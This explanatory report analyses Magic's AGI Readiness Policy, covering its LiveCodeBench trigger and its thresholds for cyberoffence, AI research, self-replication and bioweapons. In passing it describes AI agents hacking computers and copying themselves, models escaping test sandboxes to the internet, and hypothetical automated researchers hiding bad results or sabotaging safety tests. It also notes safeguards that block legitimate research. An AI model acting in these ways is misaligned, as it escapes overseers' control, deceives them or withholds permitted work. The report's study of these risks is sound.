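# Magic's AGI Readiness Policy and the coding score that triggers it

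## What is Magic, and why did it write a safety policy so early?

Magic is a small San Francisco company that trains its own AI models to write software. In the summer of 2024 it published its AGI Readiness Policy. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system able to do most of the intellectual work that people do. In the policy, Magic promised to test its models for dangerous abilities and to build safeguards around them once the models reached a set level of programming skill.

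Most of the large AI developers now publish a safety policy. Magic's is unusual because the company wrote it when it had no frontier model (one at or near the highest general capability available at the time). Magic was a pre-frontier developer, meaning that it trained its own models but they were well behind the leaders'. Its policy therefore covered dangers that its models could not yet pose.

### The company and its models

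Eric Steinberger, the chief executive, and Sebastian De Ro, the chief technology officer, founded Magic in 2022. The company is a public benefit corporation, meaning it is committed to a public purpose as well as to profit, according to *Magic*, a page by CapitalG, one of its investors. As a student, Steinberger worked part-time at FAIR, Facebook's AI laboratory, on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. In Sequoia Capital's *Founder Eric Steinberger on Magic’s Counterintuitive Approach to Pursuing AGI*, a 2024 podcast interview, he says he also started a climate charity and left it when he decided that AGI was much closer than he had thought.

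Google Cloud, which supplies Magic with computing power, says Magic's goal is an "automated AI software engineer and researcher". Steinberger reasoned in the interview that a model good enough at software engineering could do everybody's job at Magic, which is building AI models. Such a model could then improve its successors and do alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to behave as their developers intend.

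He was just as firm that Magic had to train its own models. He argued that a company renting a model from a competitor is vulnerable, because the competitor can raise the price and launch a rival product. Training its own models also means Magic can't leave much of the safety testing to another developer, as a firm that builds on somebody else's model can.

Magic's main offering in 2024 was a model with a very long context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Magic's *100M Token Context Windows* (2024), posted on 29 August, introduced LTM-2-mini, with a claimed window of 100 million tokens, which are words or pieces of words. That is about 10 million lines of code, or 750 novels. Magic wanted the model to have a customer's whole codebase, documentation and libraries available as it worked, so that it need not rely on what it had imperfectly retained from training.

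To test this, Magic built a benchmark named HashHop. The model receives a shuffled list of links between random character strings and must follow a chain of links from a given string. Random strings carry no meaning, so the model cannot guess or compress them and has to keep the whole list available. Magic trained its architecture on such strings and let it write out the intermediate links. Magic reported perfect recall up to 32 million tokens and between 85% and 95% at 100 million, for chains of up to six links.

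Magic also claimed large memory savings. It calculated that Meta's large model Llama 3.1 405B must store roughly half a megabyte for every token in its context. At 100 million tokens, it would need 51 terabytes for a single user, or the memory of 638 Nvidia H100 chips. Magic said its own model would need a small fraction of one chip's memory.

Magic made all of these measurements itself. Other researchers can download HashHop but not the model. Magic also conceded that being able to look things up in an enormous text doesn't make a model a good programmer. It had trained a prototype, several orders of magnitude smaller than the frontier models of the day, on code changes, and said that the prototype did not yet write code well enough. The two successes it showed were a calculator, built with an interface toolkit that the model had seen only in its context, and a password-strength meter for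 Documenso, an open-source project. Magic added that the instructions for the second task were more specific than a real user's would be.

The August post nonetheless announced a $320 million round from Eric Schmidt, Jane Street, Sequoia, Atlassian and others. Magic gives its total funding as $515 million, while Data Phoenix reported $465 million, and the difference remains unexplained. Either total comes to at least $20 million for each of Magic's 23 employees. The company had 8,000 H100s and was training a larger model, LTM-2.

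Magic had no product to sell, as Data Phoenix noted at the time, and had still released none by September 2026. LLM Reference, a third-party directory, lists LTM-2-mini as a research prototype that the public cannot download or use through an API.

### Where safety policies of this kind come from

Frontier safety policies were barely a year old when Magic adopted one. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea in 2023, and a company published the first one that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) describes them as protocols for keeping the risks of state-of-the-art models at an acceptable level, but notes in a footnote that there is no agreed definition of "acceptable".

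These documents rely on three ideas that also apply to keeping a small child safe at home. Suppose her parents worry that she will one day push a chair to the kitchen counter, climb up, open the cupboard and swallow the pills inside. That is a threat model, a description of how an ability could lead to severe harm. So they replace the pills with a biscuit and watch whether she can get to it. This is a dangerous-capability evaluation, a test of whether a model could do, or help someone do, something that causes severe harm. They use a biscuit because a child who sees no reason to climb may look as if she can't. They also agree beforehand that if she can reach the cupboard, they will lock the pills in a box. That is a conditional commitment, a promise of the form "if our model can do X, we will do Y".

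Magic uses a coding score to decide when to start testing its models for dangerous capabilities, much as parents might wait for a child's first steps before testing whether she can climb. Walking is harmless in itself, but it is easy to notice and should come well before climbing. Magic's approach works only if its models reach the coding score before they develop dangerous capabilities.

By the spring of 2024, three companies had detailed safety policies: Anthropic (the Responsible Scaling Policy), OpenAI (the Preparedness Framework) and Google DeepMind (the Frontier Safety Framework). On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). According to the government's press release, each company would publish a framework for measuring the risks of its frontier models and state at what point a severe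 risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it. In the most extreme circumstances, a company would not develop or deploy a model if safeguards could not keep a risk below that point. The frameworks were due before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

The commitments are voluntary, but they turned a practice of three companies into something governments expected of many. By December 2025, METR counted twelve published policies, including Magic's.

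### Which came first, the policy or the pledge?

Magic was not one of the sixteen. It joined on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit began, together with Nvidia and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai. MLex (2025) reported the additions from an update to the British government's list.

By then its policy had been public for at least seven months. The exact publication date is uncertain, but Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described the policy and quoted from it in issue 378 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, on 6 July 2024 (Clark, 2024). Magic published the policy within about seven weeks of the Seoul summit, perhaps with the summit in mind, but no promise it made there required it to.

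As a result, the policy was easy to overlook. The first edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (August 2024) covered only the three older frameworks, presumably because it started from the Seoul signatories. METR knew about Magic's policy, since according to Clark it had advised on the drafting.

### Magic's reasons

Magic explains its reasons for the policy only briefly. It writes that at least four threat models become a concern as its systems become more capable. It also says that security matters because safeguards such as training a model to refuse harmful requests generally work only while the developer alone holds the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Someone who steals the weights can get around the safeguards.

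Magic went a little further in its August 2024 post. It wrote that people should treat sufficiently advanced AI with the same sensitivity as the nuclear industry, and that it wanted to push for higher regulatory standards. This is a strong statement from a 23-person startup about its own line of work. It also comes at the end of a post that announces a funding round and advertises for a Head of Security, so recruitment and reputation may have partly motivated it.

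Steinberger did not mention the policy in the Sequoia interview. His interviewer, Sonya Huang, whose firm had invested in Magic, asked mostly about research and competition. He thought an AI that works like a first-rate human colleague was a "very small number" of years away, and "way less" than ten. He also imagined running a million copies of an outstanding AI researcher and perhaps solving alignment that way, though he admitted that he was simplifying and being idealistic.

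Magic set out to build a model that can replace leading machine-learning researchers. Its policy lists that ability among the dangers that would require Magic to put strong safeguards in place.

Magic does not explain the timing, but these statements suggest that it saw itself as close to the frontier in mid-2024, so the policy probably seemed less early then than it does now. Magic had the chips, it was about to train a much larger model, and its chief executive thought AGI was a few years off at most. A company that believed this would want to design the tests before the large model existed, because designing them takes time and a finished model creates pressure to release it.

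Clark read it similarly, as insurance in case Magic trained something very powerful. He welcomed it because developers often discover a model's abilities only after releasing it. But he cautioned that a company can prepare tests only for misuses it has already thought of.

### The policy in outline

Under Magic's plan, the duty to evaluate and safeguard its models begins when they reach a set score on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming-contest problems labeled by date. METR observes that Magic and xAI rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks, while most other developers do not.

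Beyond the trigger lie four risk domains:

- cyberoffence
- AI research and development
- autonomous replication and adaptation, in which a model keeps itself running and makes copies of itself
- assistance with biological weapons, which Magic includes only as a potential concern

For each domain, Magic sketches a capability level at which a model would need strong safeguards. It calls these levels illustrative. Magic planned to develop detailed evaluations with help from outside experts before deploying a frontier coding model.

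Magic also had not yet worked out most of its safeguards. It gives two examples of how it might protect a model in public use: training it to refuse harmful requests and monitoring its outputs for misuse. It says other kinds will probably be needed, and promises to publish the full set by the time it finishes implementing the policy.

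## When do the policy's evaluation duties begin?

Magic's evaluation duties begin when one of its models scores above 50% on LiveCodeBench at the end of a training run. Magic also uses private coding benchmarks with their own thresholds, and it makes a separate promise about any model that exceeds the current frontier of coding performance.

### The wording of the trigger

Magic will act when, "at the end of a training run", its models "exceed a threshold of 50% accuracy on LiveCodeBench", so a score of exactly 50% is not enough. Magic must then "incorporate a full system of dangerous capabilities evaluations and planned mitigations" into its policy "prior to substantial further model development, or publicly deploying such models". METR quotes this central sentence of the policy in its collection of safety policies.

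Read literally, this means that once its models pass 50%, Magic must finish writing the parts of the policy it had only sketched in 2024. The policy also commits Magic to halting model development if the dangerous-capability evaluations aren't ready when its models pass the thresholds, until they are.

Magic does not define "substantial". A short training run to fix a bug in a finished model probably isn't substantial, and training a much larger model surely is. Most of the work a company does after one model and before the next falls between these two cases.

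Magic separately promises that before it publicly deploys a model that exceeds the current frontier of coding performance, it will evaluate the model for dangerous capabilities and make sure sufficient protective measures are in place. METR's first mention of Magic's policy, a footnote in August 2024, summarized only this promise.

The 50% threshold is fixed, but the frontier rises whenever another company releases a better coding model. A Magic model could therefore pass 50% and still be far behind the leading models. The promise about frontier models would not apply to it, but Magic would still have to act because the model had passed the threshold.

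Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They warn that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards slip across the industry. A fixed score like Magic's 50% threshold has an advantage here, because the company can't avoid its evaluation duties by pointing to a rival's higher score.

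### How LiveCodeBench works

Jain, Han and colleagues introduced the benchmark in *LiveCodeBench* (2024) to address a weakness of older coding tests. Those tests used a fixed set of problems, which spread across the internet with their solutions and ended up in the text used to train new models. A model could then score well by reproducing answers from its training data instead of solving the problems, which researchers call contamination.

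Jain and colleagues collect their problems from programming contests on three websites, LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces. The contests run all year, so new problems appear regularly, and each has a publication date. A tester can look up when a model's training data ends and count only the problems published later.

The dates also help expose contamination. Jain and colleagues found that a DeepSeek coding model did much worse on LeetCode problems from September 2023 onwards than on earlier ones, which suggests it had been trained on some of the earlier problems.

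A typical problem fits on a page. The contest organisers might describe a row of houses, give the cost of painting each house in each of three colours, and ask for the cheapest way to paint the row so that no two neighbours match. The model has to write a complete program that solves this for any row of houses. The tester runs the program on hidden inputs and compares its outputs with the correct ones. The problem counts as solved only if the program gets every output right within a time limit.

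The usual score is pass@1, the share of problems a model solves with a single attempt. A language model's output is partly random, so it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. To reduce the effect of this randomness, Jain and colleagues collect ten answers to each problem. A model's score on a problem is the fraction of its ten answers that are correct, and pass@1 is the average of these scores over all the problems.

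If a model solves one of three test problems every time, another five times out of ten, and the last one never, its pass@1 is (1 + 0.5 + 0)/3, or 50%. That falls just short of Magic's trigger, which requires a score above 50%.

Jain and colleagues score models separately on four LiveCodeBench tasks: writing programs, repairing faulty ones, predicting what a given program will output, and working out the correct output for a test input from the problem's description. Developers who quote a single LiveCodeBench score usually mean the program-writing task. Magic presumably did too, though "accuracy on LiveCodeBench" could refer to any of the four.

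### What 50% meant in mid-2024

Magic's sentence about the threshold begins "Based on these scores". METR doesn't reproduce the scores, but they were most likely those of leading models. If so, Magic chose 50% to mark the level of the best models at the time.

METR's later *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* fits that reading. It is a template for developers in Magic's position. It leaves the LiveCodeBench threshold blank and gives one score for comparison, the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 48.8% pass@1 on problems published between 1 April and 1 June 2024. Anthropic released that model in June 2024, around the time Magic published its policy, and it was then among the best public coding models.

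A Magic model would therefore have had to score slightly higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet to set off the trigger. The difference of 1.2 points is about one problem in a hundred.

That is late to start preparing. In its template, METR tells developers to set such thresholds "significantly below" the scores of human experts and leading models, so that serious testing begins while a model is still clearly behind. A developer following this advice might have written 35% or 40% in the blank. The template also includes benchmarks in other subjects, such as biology and hacking, and reaching the threshold on any one of them triggers the full evaluations.

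There is a reasonable case for Magic's higher threshold. Anybody could already use Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a Magic model that only equalled it would have added little danger. Magic gives a similar reason why it may one day raise the threshold. The argument works for a model that passes 50% gradually, but not for one that goes from 30% to 70% in a single training run.

### When Magic has to measure

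Such a jump is possible because Magic measures the coding score at the end of a training run, which can take months for a large model. A model such as LTM-2 could be well past 50% before the trigger applied to it.

Stelling and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for a related weakness. The company reassesses a model when it notices meaningful new capabilities. They object that by then the jump in capabilities may be larger than the company's safeguards can handle, and would prefer tests at frequent, regular intervals.

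Some developers test more often. Microsoft's policy, which METR quotes, has the company run preliminary tests during pretraining, after pretraining and before deployment. Microsoft also repeats them at least every six months, because better tools and further training can improve a finished model. Under METR's template, the developer also forecasts how much computing power it would take to reach the thresholds, and its chief executive is warned when a model is getting close.

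As a partial substitute, Magic promises to appoint a staff member to report its systems' current benchmark scores to the board every quarter. Suppose a model scores 47% when its training ends, and Magic's engineers then raise the score to 54% by building better software around it. The board should learn of this within three months. But no training run has ended in the meantime, so Magic could argue that the trigger has not yet applied.

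### How one model could score both 46% and 53%

Even at an agreed moment, the score depends on how Magic measures it. Suppose a new model solves 46 of 100 problems from one period and 53 of 100 from another. It misses the threshold on the first set and passes it on the second. If Magic pools the two sets, the model has solved 99 of 200 problems, or 49.5%, and misses the threshold.

The higher score might come from older problems, some of which the model had seen in training, or from an easier batch, since contests vary in difficulty. It might also be luck. A model with an even chance of solving each problem will typically score about five points above or below 50% on a set of 100. Two such scores will typically differ by about seven points, which is as large as the gap here.

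In the passages that METR quotes, Magic doesn't name a period. It leaves open several other choices that could matter more:

- **The number of attempts.** Imagine a problem that a model gets right on three answers out of ten. It earns 0.3 for that problem under pass@1. If the tester draws five of the ten answers and accepts the problem as solved when any of them is correct, the chance of success rises to about 92%. A model far below 50% on single attempts could be far above it on five.

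- **Tools.** A model that can run its program on the sample inputs will catch some of its own mistakes. If the invented model repaired five of the 54 programs it got wrong in the first set, it would go from 46% to 51%.

- **The version of the model.** A base model, fresh from pretraining, has learned to continue text and may answer a contest problem clumsily. The same model usually does better after fine-tuning, and better still after reinforcement learning on programming problems. Magic doesn't specify whether each of these stages counts as a training run.

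- **The material in front of the model.** Magic's very long context window has room for a huge archive of solved contest problems. A model with such an archive at hand might find a close relative of the problem it is working on. Magic would have to decide whether that counts as solving it.

Parents who plan to start testing when their child takes her first steps can have the same trouble if only one of them counts steps taken while she holds somebody's hand.

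For an early warning, it makes sense to measure the model under the conditions in which it does best. Magic would lose some time and money by testing too soon, but it could develop or release a dangerous model unexamined if it tested too late. METR compared twelve policies and found that seven, not including Magic's, commit to this kind of thorough elicitation, the effort to bring out everything a model can do. OpenAI, for instance, promises to test with its most capable settings and the best supporting software, and it treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

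Magic could settle most of these questions by stating the test conditions in one line. When METR reports Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score, it gives the model version, the number of attempts and the period in a short bracket. Without such a line, a company that wanted to delay the evaluations could choose the conditions that give a lower score and still claim to have kept its commitment. Stelling and colleagues see this problem across the industry, where commitments are often too vague for outsiders to determine whether companies have kept them.

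Magic's commercial interests limit this freedom somewhat. A company that sells coding models wants to advertise high scores, and customers or journalists could compare any score Magic advertised with the threshold in its policy.

### The private benchmarks

Magic's engineering team runs the tests on the public and private benchmarks, "potentially in collaboration with external advisers". If the team sees evidence that a system has exceeded the thresholds "on the public and private benchmarks", it must immediately tell the company's leadership and board. METR, which quotes these passages, does not name the private benchmarks or give their thresholds.

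The "and" makes it unclear whether a model has to pass both kinds of threshold before the evaluation duties begin. A high enough LiveCodeBench score should be sufficient, because Magic mentions only that benchmark in the sentence that sets the 50% threshold. It is less clear whether a private benchmark score alone would be. Magic promises to halt development if its models exceed "these benchmark thresholds" before its evaluations are ready, and the plural suggests that it meant the private thresholds to count too.

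The public score is much easier for outsiders to check than a private one. Anyone can download LiveCodeBench's problems and grading software, and anyone with access to a model can repeat the test. But Magic has not released its models, so for now outsiders can examine the test but can't check Magic's result. If Magic released a model, outsiders could measure its public score within days. They still couldn't check its score on a private benchmark, because they wouldn't have the problems.

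The private tests could still detect improvements that LiveCodeBench would miss. LiveCodeBench uses short, self-contained contest problems, while Magic builds models to work with a customer's entire codebase. A model might become excellent at finding and changing the right ten lines among ten million but remain mediocre at contest problems. A benchmark based on work in large codebases would measure that improvement. Its problems would also be unlikely to leak into training data, as long as Magic kept them private.

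This route is weak because Magic chooses the problems, sets the threshold, runs the test and reports the result to its own board. If it set the threshold too high, nobody outside would be able to object. METR's template gives outsiders more information by having the developer publish its benchmark scores whenever it releases a model and regularly share them with an independent auditor.

Magic can also change the trigger. It may raise the threshold if public evidence emerges that models that score above it can "freely proliferate" without a significant catastrophic risk, and it may replace the public or private benchmarks. Any change needs the board's approval, with input from outside advisers on security and AI safety. METR quoted the 50% threshold in March 2025 and again in December, so Magic had apparently not raised it by then.

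Under METR's template, the developer announces each change when adopting it and keeps a public log. Magic makes no such promise in the passages METR quotes. A new public threshold would at least appear in a revised policy, but Magic could change a private one without anyone outside the company noticing.

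## Which dangers does the policy name, and how severe must they be?

Magic describes the capability level for each of its four risk domains in only a sentence or two. Its staff will have to turn those sentences into tests.

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, recommends starting from the hardest test a developer could run in practice, which he calls a limit eval. For biological weapons, the limit eval might require a model to guide an amateur through a harmless laboratory task as difficult as making the weapon. The developer then designs tests that are easier to run and that any model able to pass the limit eval should also pass. A model that fails one of these easier tests probably lacks the dangerous ability. A model that passes the limit eval might still be harmless, but no practical test could show that, so Karnofsky would have the developer assume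 the danger is real. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Cyberoffence

A model reaches this level when it is "effective at real-world cyberoffense operations". Magic gives three examples, which METR quotes:

- An expert attacker can discover zero-days, or break critical infrastructure, for a tenth of the previous cost or less. A zero-day is a software flaw that the people who could fix it don't yet know about. Critical infrastructure includes power grids and water plants.
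- An attacker can get classified information from a major government that was previously out of reach.
- An attacker with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing power has a "substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure.

Magic doesn't say whether a model must match all three. Matching one is presumably enough, since a model that helps a student shut down a power grid is dangerous even if it can't steal state secrets.

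The tenfold rule could apply early. Suppose an expert team spends $400,000 finding a flaw in the software that runs power stations and $100,000 turning it into a working attack. A new model cuts the cost of finding the flaw to $20,000 but doesn't help build the attack. The model has reached the level because discovery is now twenty times cheaper, even though the whole attack still costs $120,000, which is only about four times cheaper. Karnofsky doubts that finding flaws is a major danger by itself, because software developers can use the same model to find and patch them first. He worries more about models finding so many valuable flaws that defenders can't patch them fast enough.

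Magic also doesn't say what it would compare the new cost with. If two successive models each make discovery five times cheaper than the previous model did, together they make it 25 times cheaper, but neither achieves a tenfold reduction over its predecessor. OpenAI avoids this problem in some of its levels by comparing a model's help with biological weapons to the tools available in 2021, and its help with AI research to how OpenAI's researchers worked in 2024.

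Few undergraduates have $1 million to spend on computing, but a criminal gang might have the money and lack the experts. Magic could test this case by giving ten students the model, the budget and three months to attack a replica of a power company's network. If two of them succeeded, Magic would have to decide whether 20% is a substantial chance. It would also have to decide what counts as breaking infrastructure, which could range from stopping one town's water pumps for an afternoon to blacking out a country. Amazon sets a lower bar, requiring only that a model enable a moderately skilled person to discover valuable new flaws and automate attacks that exploit them.

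Frontier models may already have reached the tenfold example. In *The Technical Problems of AI Safety are Solved*, a trade-press column, Davis writes that her publication's website went down on 21 October 2026 because of a flaw in PHP, a programming language used for websites. She says the flaw affected about 70% of websites worldwide, and that two security firms, Calif and Wiz, found it with AI tools from OpenAI and Google. So experts with AI help have found a very valuable zero-day, but they were defenders, and Davis doesn't say what the search cost or how much of it the AI did.

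There is also some evidence that models can get past real barriers. According to LBC's *Tech giants pledge action after AI chief urges slowdown* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed to security tests in which advanced models reportedly found ways to access the internet. Breaking into a power grid is much harder, and it is unclear whether a model could enable an undergraduate to do it.

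### AI research and development

A model reaches this level if it can bring about a "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective compute scaling" or "effectively replace high-level machine learning researchers". Magic is concerned that such a model might help to spread or strengthen other dangerous AI abilities.

Effective compute accounts for better methods as well as more chips. A developer can double it by doubling its computing power or by learning to train an equally good model with half the computation.

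To measure an acceleration, Magic would need a baseline pace. Karnofsky suggests the pace of 2022 to 2024, a period of rapid progress with good data. OpenAI sets a more specific threshold for its highest level. A model must produce a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equal progress took in 2024, and the faster pace must last for several months.

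Even with a clear baseline, it would be hard to tell what caused the acceleration, as Magic's own research shows. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) charts how efficiently successive versions of the company's training method use computing power. The early 2026 version was 1.9 times as efficient as the one from late 2024. July's version was 11 times as efficient as the early 2026 one, and September's was 24 times as efficient as July's. The first gain took more than a year and the last about two months.

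If those figures are right, the acceleration is dramatic by any ordinary standard, but it counts towards the level only if a model helped cause it. Magic attributes the gain to tens of changes to the model's design, training and data, and doesn't say how much AI contributed to them. Some of the gain may also have come from fixing early problems, since Magic says its first attempts to train larger models kept failing. Magic could estimate the model's contribution by having some researchers work without it for a few weeks, though the comparison would be rough with such a small team.

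Replacing researchers is easier to picture but just as hard to define. If a model designs, runs and analyses every experiment while a senior researcher spends an hour a day choosing which results to pursue, it is unclear whether the model has replaced her. Google DeepMind's test would be whether the model could take over all the work of any team improving AI at Google for about the same cost. Anthropic's lower level for AI research, in the version METR quotes, required only that a model fully automate an entry-level researcher's job, which is a lower bar than Magic's reference to "high-level" researchers.

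The startup Recursive claimed in October 2026 to have automated much of this work. According to Infobae's *Una startup liberó un modelo de IA* (2026), a small team built a coding model named Flint in under four months with the help of Eureka Machine, an AI system that proposes research ideas, carries them out, tests them and decides what to try next. Recursive's chief executive, Richard Socher, said AI had done and improved almost every part of the process. In one of the company's examples, the system started from a design with 35 billion parameters and tried different configurations before choosing one with 40 billion. In another, it compressed part of the model that developers usually leave alone, then added a training stage to recover the lost accuracy.

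*Recursive Flint is a free laptop coding model built largely by AI* (Constantin, 2026) presents Flint as Recursive's first step towards a superintelligence that improves itself. Its examples of AI's work on Flint show skilled engineering, but they come from Recursive itself, and people still took part. Flint is also small enough to run on a laptop, and tuning a small model is easier than choosing a research direction for a frontier developer, which is a large part of a senior researcher's job. So it is unclear whether any model has reached the level set in Magic's policy, but Recursive's account, if accurate, suggests that one could soon.

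### When the danger is also the goal

Magic still wants its models to reach this level. In September 2026 it said its goal was to build the best model "for coding and autonomous AI R&D". Magic could train a model to refuse to help hackers and still sell it to programmers, but a model that refused to do AI research would defeat the company's purpose.

On its careers page, Magic argues that automating research is the most promising path to safe AGI, because it would "solve alignment more reliably than humans can alone". The argument has some merit, because much of alignment research is the same kind of work as other AI research: writing code, training models and running experiments. A model that did this work well could try hundreds of ideas in the time a small team needs for one. Magic also says it is putting significant work into alignment training.

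The main objection is that automation would probably speed up other AI research more. A researcher can see fairly quickly whether a change makes a model better at predicting code, but nobody has an equally quick and reliable test of whether a model shares its developer's aims. Karnofsky estimates that the top teams have at most a few hundred researchers and engineers each, and that a model that could do their work could be like adding hundreds of thousands more. He warns that training methods might then change so fast that models become more likely to develop dangerous goals of their own. A company or country a few months ahead could also end up with vastly more capable AI than everyone else.

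Magic would also have to trust the automated researcher. If the model had goals of its own, it could do careless alignment work or hide a bad result, and its human supervisors might not notice because it would be running more experiments than they had time to check.

People who worry about alignment can disagree about what to do. LBC reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that the company did not yet have a plan for keeping a superintelligent system aligned. Magic could conclude from this that human researchers need help. Amodei instead wants the leading companies to improve their models more slowly, to give researchers and governments more time.

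Magic's policy lets the company pursue its goal, because Magic must put strong safeguards on a model that reaches the level but doesn't have to give it up. When it puts those safeguards in place also matters. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) reports on a two-day workshop whose 20 participants broadly agreed on two thresholds for automated AI research and four recommendations for developers to carry out before reaching them. METR's template for pre-frontier developers describes the danger as automation that could "outpace safety and alignment measures". If Magic adopted that wording, it would have to check whether its alignment work was keeping up, which its current policy doesn't require.

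### Autonomous replication and adaptation

To reach the replication level, a model must be able to keep itself running through cybercrime and use the proceeds to make "arbitrarily many replicas of itself". Magic assumes that somebody has given the model its own weights and prompted it to do this, so the level concerns whether a model can do it, not whether it would do so unprompted.

Measuring ability makes sense, because someone who stole the weights could give the model the same instruction. Giving the model its weights also makes the level easier to reach, since a model escaping on its own would first have to steal them.

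The level is demanding in other ways, because a model must both commit crime and make money. Suppose a model earns $3,000 a month from honest programming work and pays $2,000 for the server it runs on. It could save up for a second copy, and then both copies could earn money for more. This model falls short of Magic's level because it commits no crime. It would have met the level that Google DeepMind set in 2024, which METR quotes. That level covered any model that could acquire resources by itself and use them to run more copies on rented hardware. A model that breaks into computers and runs there for free also falls short of Magic's level, because it makes no money. Both models would be hard to shut down, so Magic would do better to leave both requirements out of the definition.

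Evidence suggests that models can already do part of this. Live in the Future's *AI Self-Replication Jumped from 6% to 81% in One Year* describes experiments by Palisade Research in which AI agents hacked remote computers and copied themselves onto them. Frontier models' success rate rose from 6% to 81% within twelve months. The account is second-hand, and the site that published it also argues that developers have relaxed their rules. The results depend heavily on how well the target computers were defended. To reach Magic's level, a model would also have to make money from crime and keep paying its own bills, and it is unclear whether any model can.

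### Biological weapons

Magic also describes a level for biological weapons, though it considers them only a potential concern, perhaps because it builds coding models. A model reaches that level if it gives expert guidance that makes such weapons easier to develop or more severe. With the model's help, a malicious non-expert could make "a viable pandemic agent", or an expert could make "a novel biological threat".

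Magic's threshold for non-experts is high. The non-expert must be able to produce the agent itself, whereas OpenAI's "High" level starts when a model gives novices meaningful help towards creating a known threat. Magic's threshold for experts may be lower than OpenAI's, because Magic doesn't say how harmful the new threat has to be, while OpenAI's "Critical" level requires it to be "highly dangerous".

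Karnofsky would test a level like this by giving people without relevant expertise safe laboratory tasks that resemble the hardest parts of making a weapon. One group would have the model, and the other would have only ordinary resources such as textbooks and search engines. Suppose three of 20 people succeed with the model and none without it. The model has helped, but Magic would have to decide whether three in 20 means that a non-expert "can" make the agent.

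Magic would also have to decide what to do if other tools gave the same help. Meta used to base its thresholds on how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model could fall below them if it added nothing that other tools didn't already provide. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* bases them on whether the model would "substantially contribute", so the same model could now meet them. Magic's phrase "with the model's help" seems closer to Meta's newer test.

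Developers have treated this danger as real without showing that a model has reached such a level. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training. That bar is lower than Magic's, and Anthropic's decision doesn't show that the model met it. Anthropic still had biology safeguards in October 2026, when it acknowledged in a report quoted by Davis that they sometimes blocked legitimate research. It remains unclear whether a frontier model can guide a non-expert through the whole process of making a pandemic agent.

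### How Magic's list compares with others

METR's December 2025 comparison of twelve policies shows how many included each of these concerns. The counts below include partial matches, such as Cohere's mention of malware and Naver's mention of biochemical weapons.

| Danger | Policies that cover it, out of twelve | Covered by Magic? |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 11 | Potentially |
| Cyberattacks | 11 | Yes |
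| Chemical weapons | 9 | No |
| AI research and development | 6 | Yes |
| Misalignment or loss of control | 3 | No |
| Manipulation | 2 | No |
| Autonomous replication, as its own domain | 1 | Yes |

Meta has since introduced a new framework, and Anthropic has rewritten its policy to separate what it will do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry.

Magic's inclusion of replication looks more unusual now than it did in 2024. In August 2024, METR found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all covered replication. The European Union, the United States and 26 other countries had also named it a severe risk after the Seoul summit. By December 2025, OpenAI had moved it to a list of topics that need more research, and neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind listed it as a separate domain.

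Leaving out chemical weapons and manipulation probably matters little for a company that sells coding models. Leaving out misalignment is more serious. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) treats losing control of a model as a different problem from its misuse for cyberattacks or biological weapons. He thinks the risk of losing control depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing internally, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong.

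Magic's replication level doesn't fill this gap, because it applies only when someone has told the model to copy itself. A research model that sabotaged its own safety tests without being asked could stay below all four levels. Google DeepMind has sketched a level for this kind of danger, based on whether a model understands its situation and can evade oversight well enough to undermine human control. Magic has more reason than most developers to add one, since it wants its models to do alignment research. Magic says an updated policy will cover safety requirements during reinforcement learning and the company's approach to alignment research, but it has not said whether the update will include a level for misalignment.

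## What does Magic promise to do once the threshold is passed?

Once one of its models scores above 50%, Magic must finish designing tests for the four dangers, and it must stop developing models if the tests aren't ready. If a test finds a dangerous capability, Magic must put safeguards on the model before releasing it widely.

The table sorts Magic's promises, all of them voluntary, by when they begin. The wording comes from the excerpts in METR's December 2025 comparison.

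| When the promise applies | What Magic promises | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | Run the coding benchmarks and tell the leadership and board at once if a model passes the thresholds | Firm |
| From the start | Report to the board every quarter | Firm, but with no date for appointing the person who reports |
| Before public release of a model that beats the coding frontier | Evaluate it for dangerous capabilities and have "sufficient protective measures" in place | Firm, but "sufficient" is open |
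| When a model passes the coding threshold | Add full evaluations and planned safeguards to the policy, and halt development if the evaluations aren't ready | Firm |
| When Magic sees evidence that its models are proficient in the risk domains | Protect the weights and restrict staff access | Firm |
| When an evaluation finds a dangerous capability | Put safeguards on the model before wide release | Firm, but the kinds of safeguard are only examples |
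| When a risk passes a "red-line" | Take safety measures, including a pause "in the worst case" | Firm, but the red line is open |

### Who writes the tests, and by when

Magic says it will develop the evaluations with input from relevant experts, but it doesn't promise to follow their advice. If a biologist objected to a draft test, Magic could leave the test unchanged without breaking its commitment.

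Magic doesn't name anyone to run the evaluations either. Its engineering team runs the coding benchmarks, so the people who train a model would probably also test it for dangerous capabilities.

Magic's first deadline will probably be the coding threshold, since a model can pass it while still behind the frontier.

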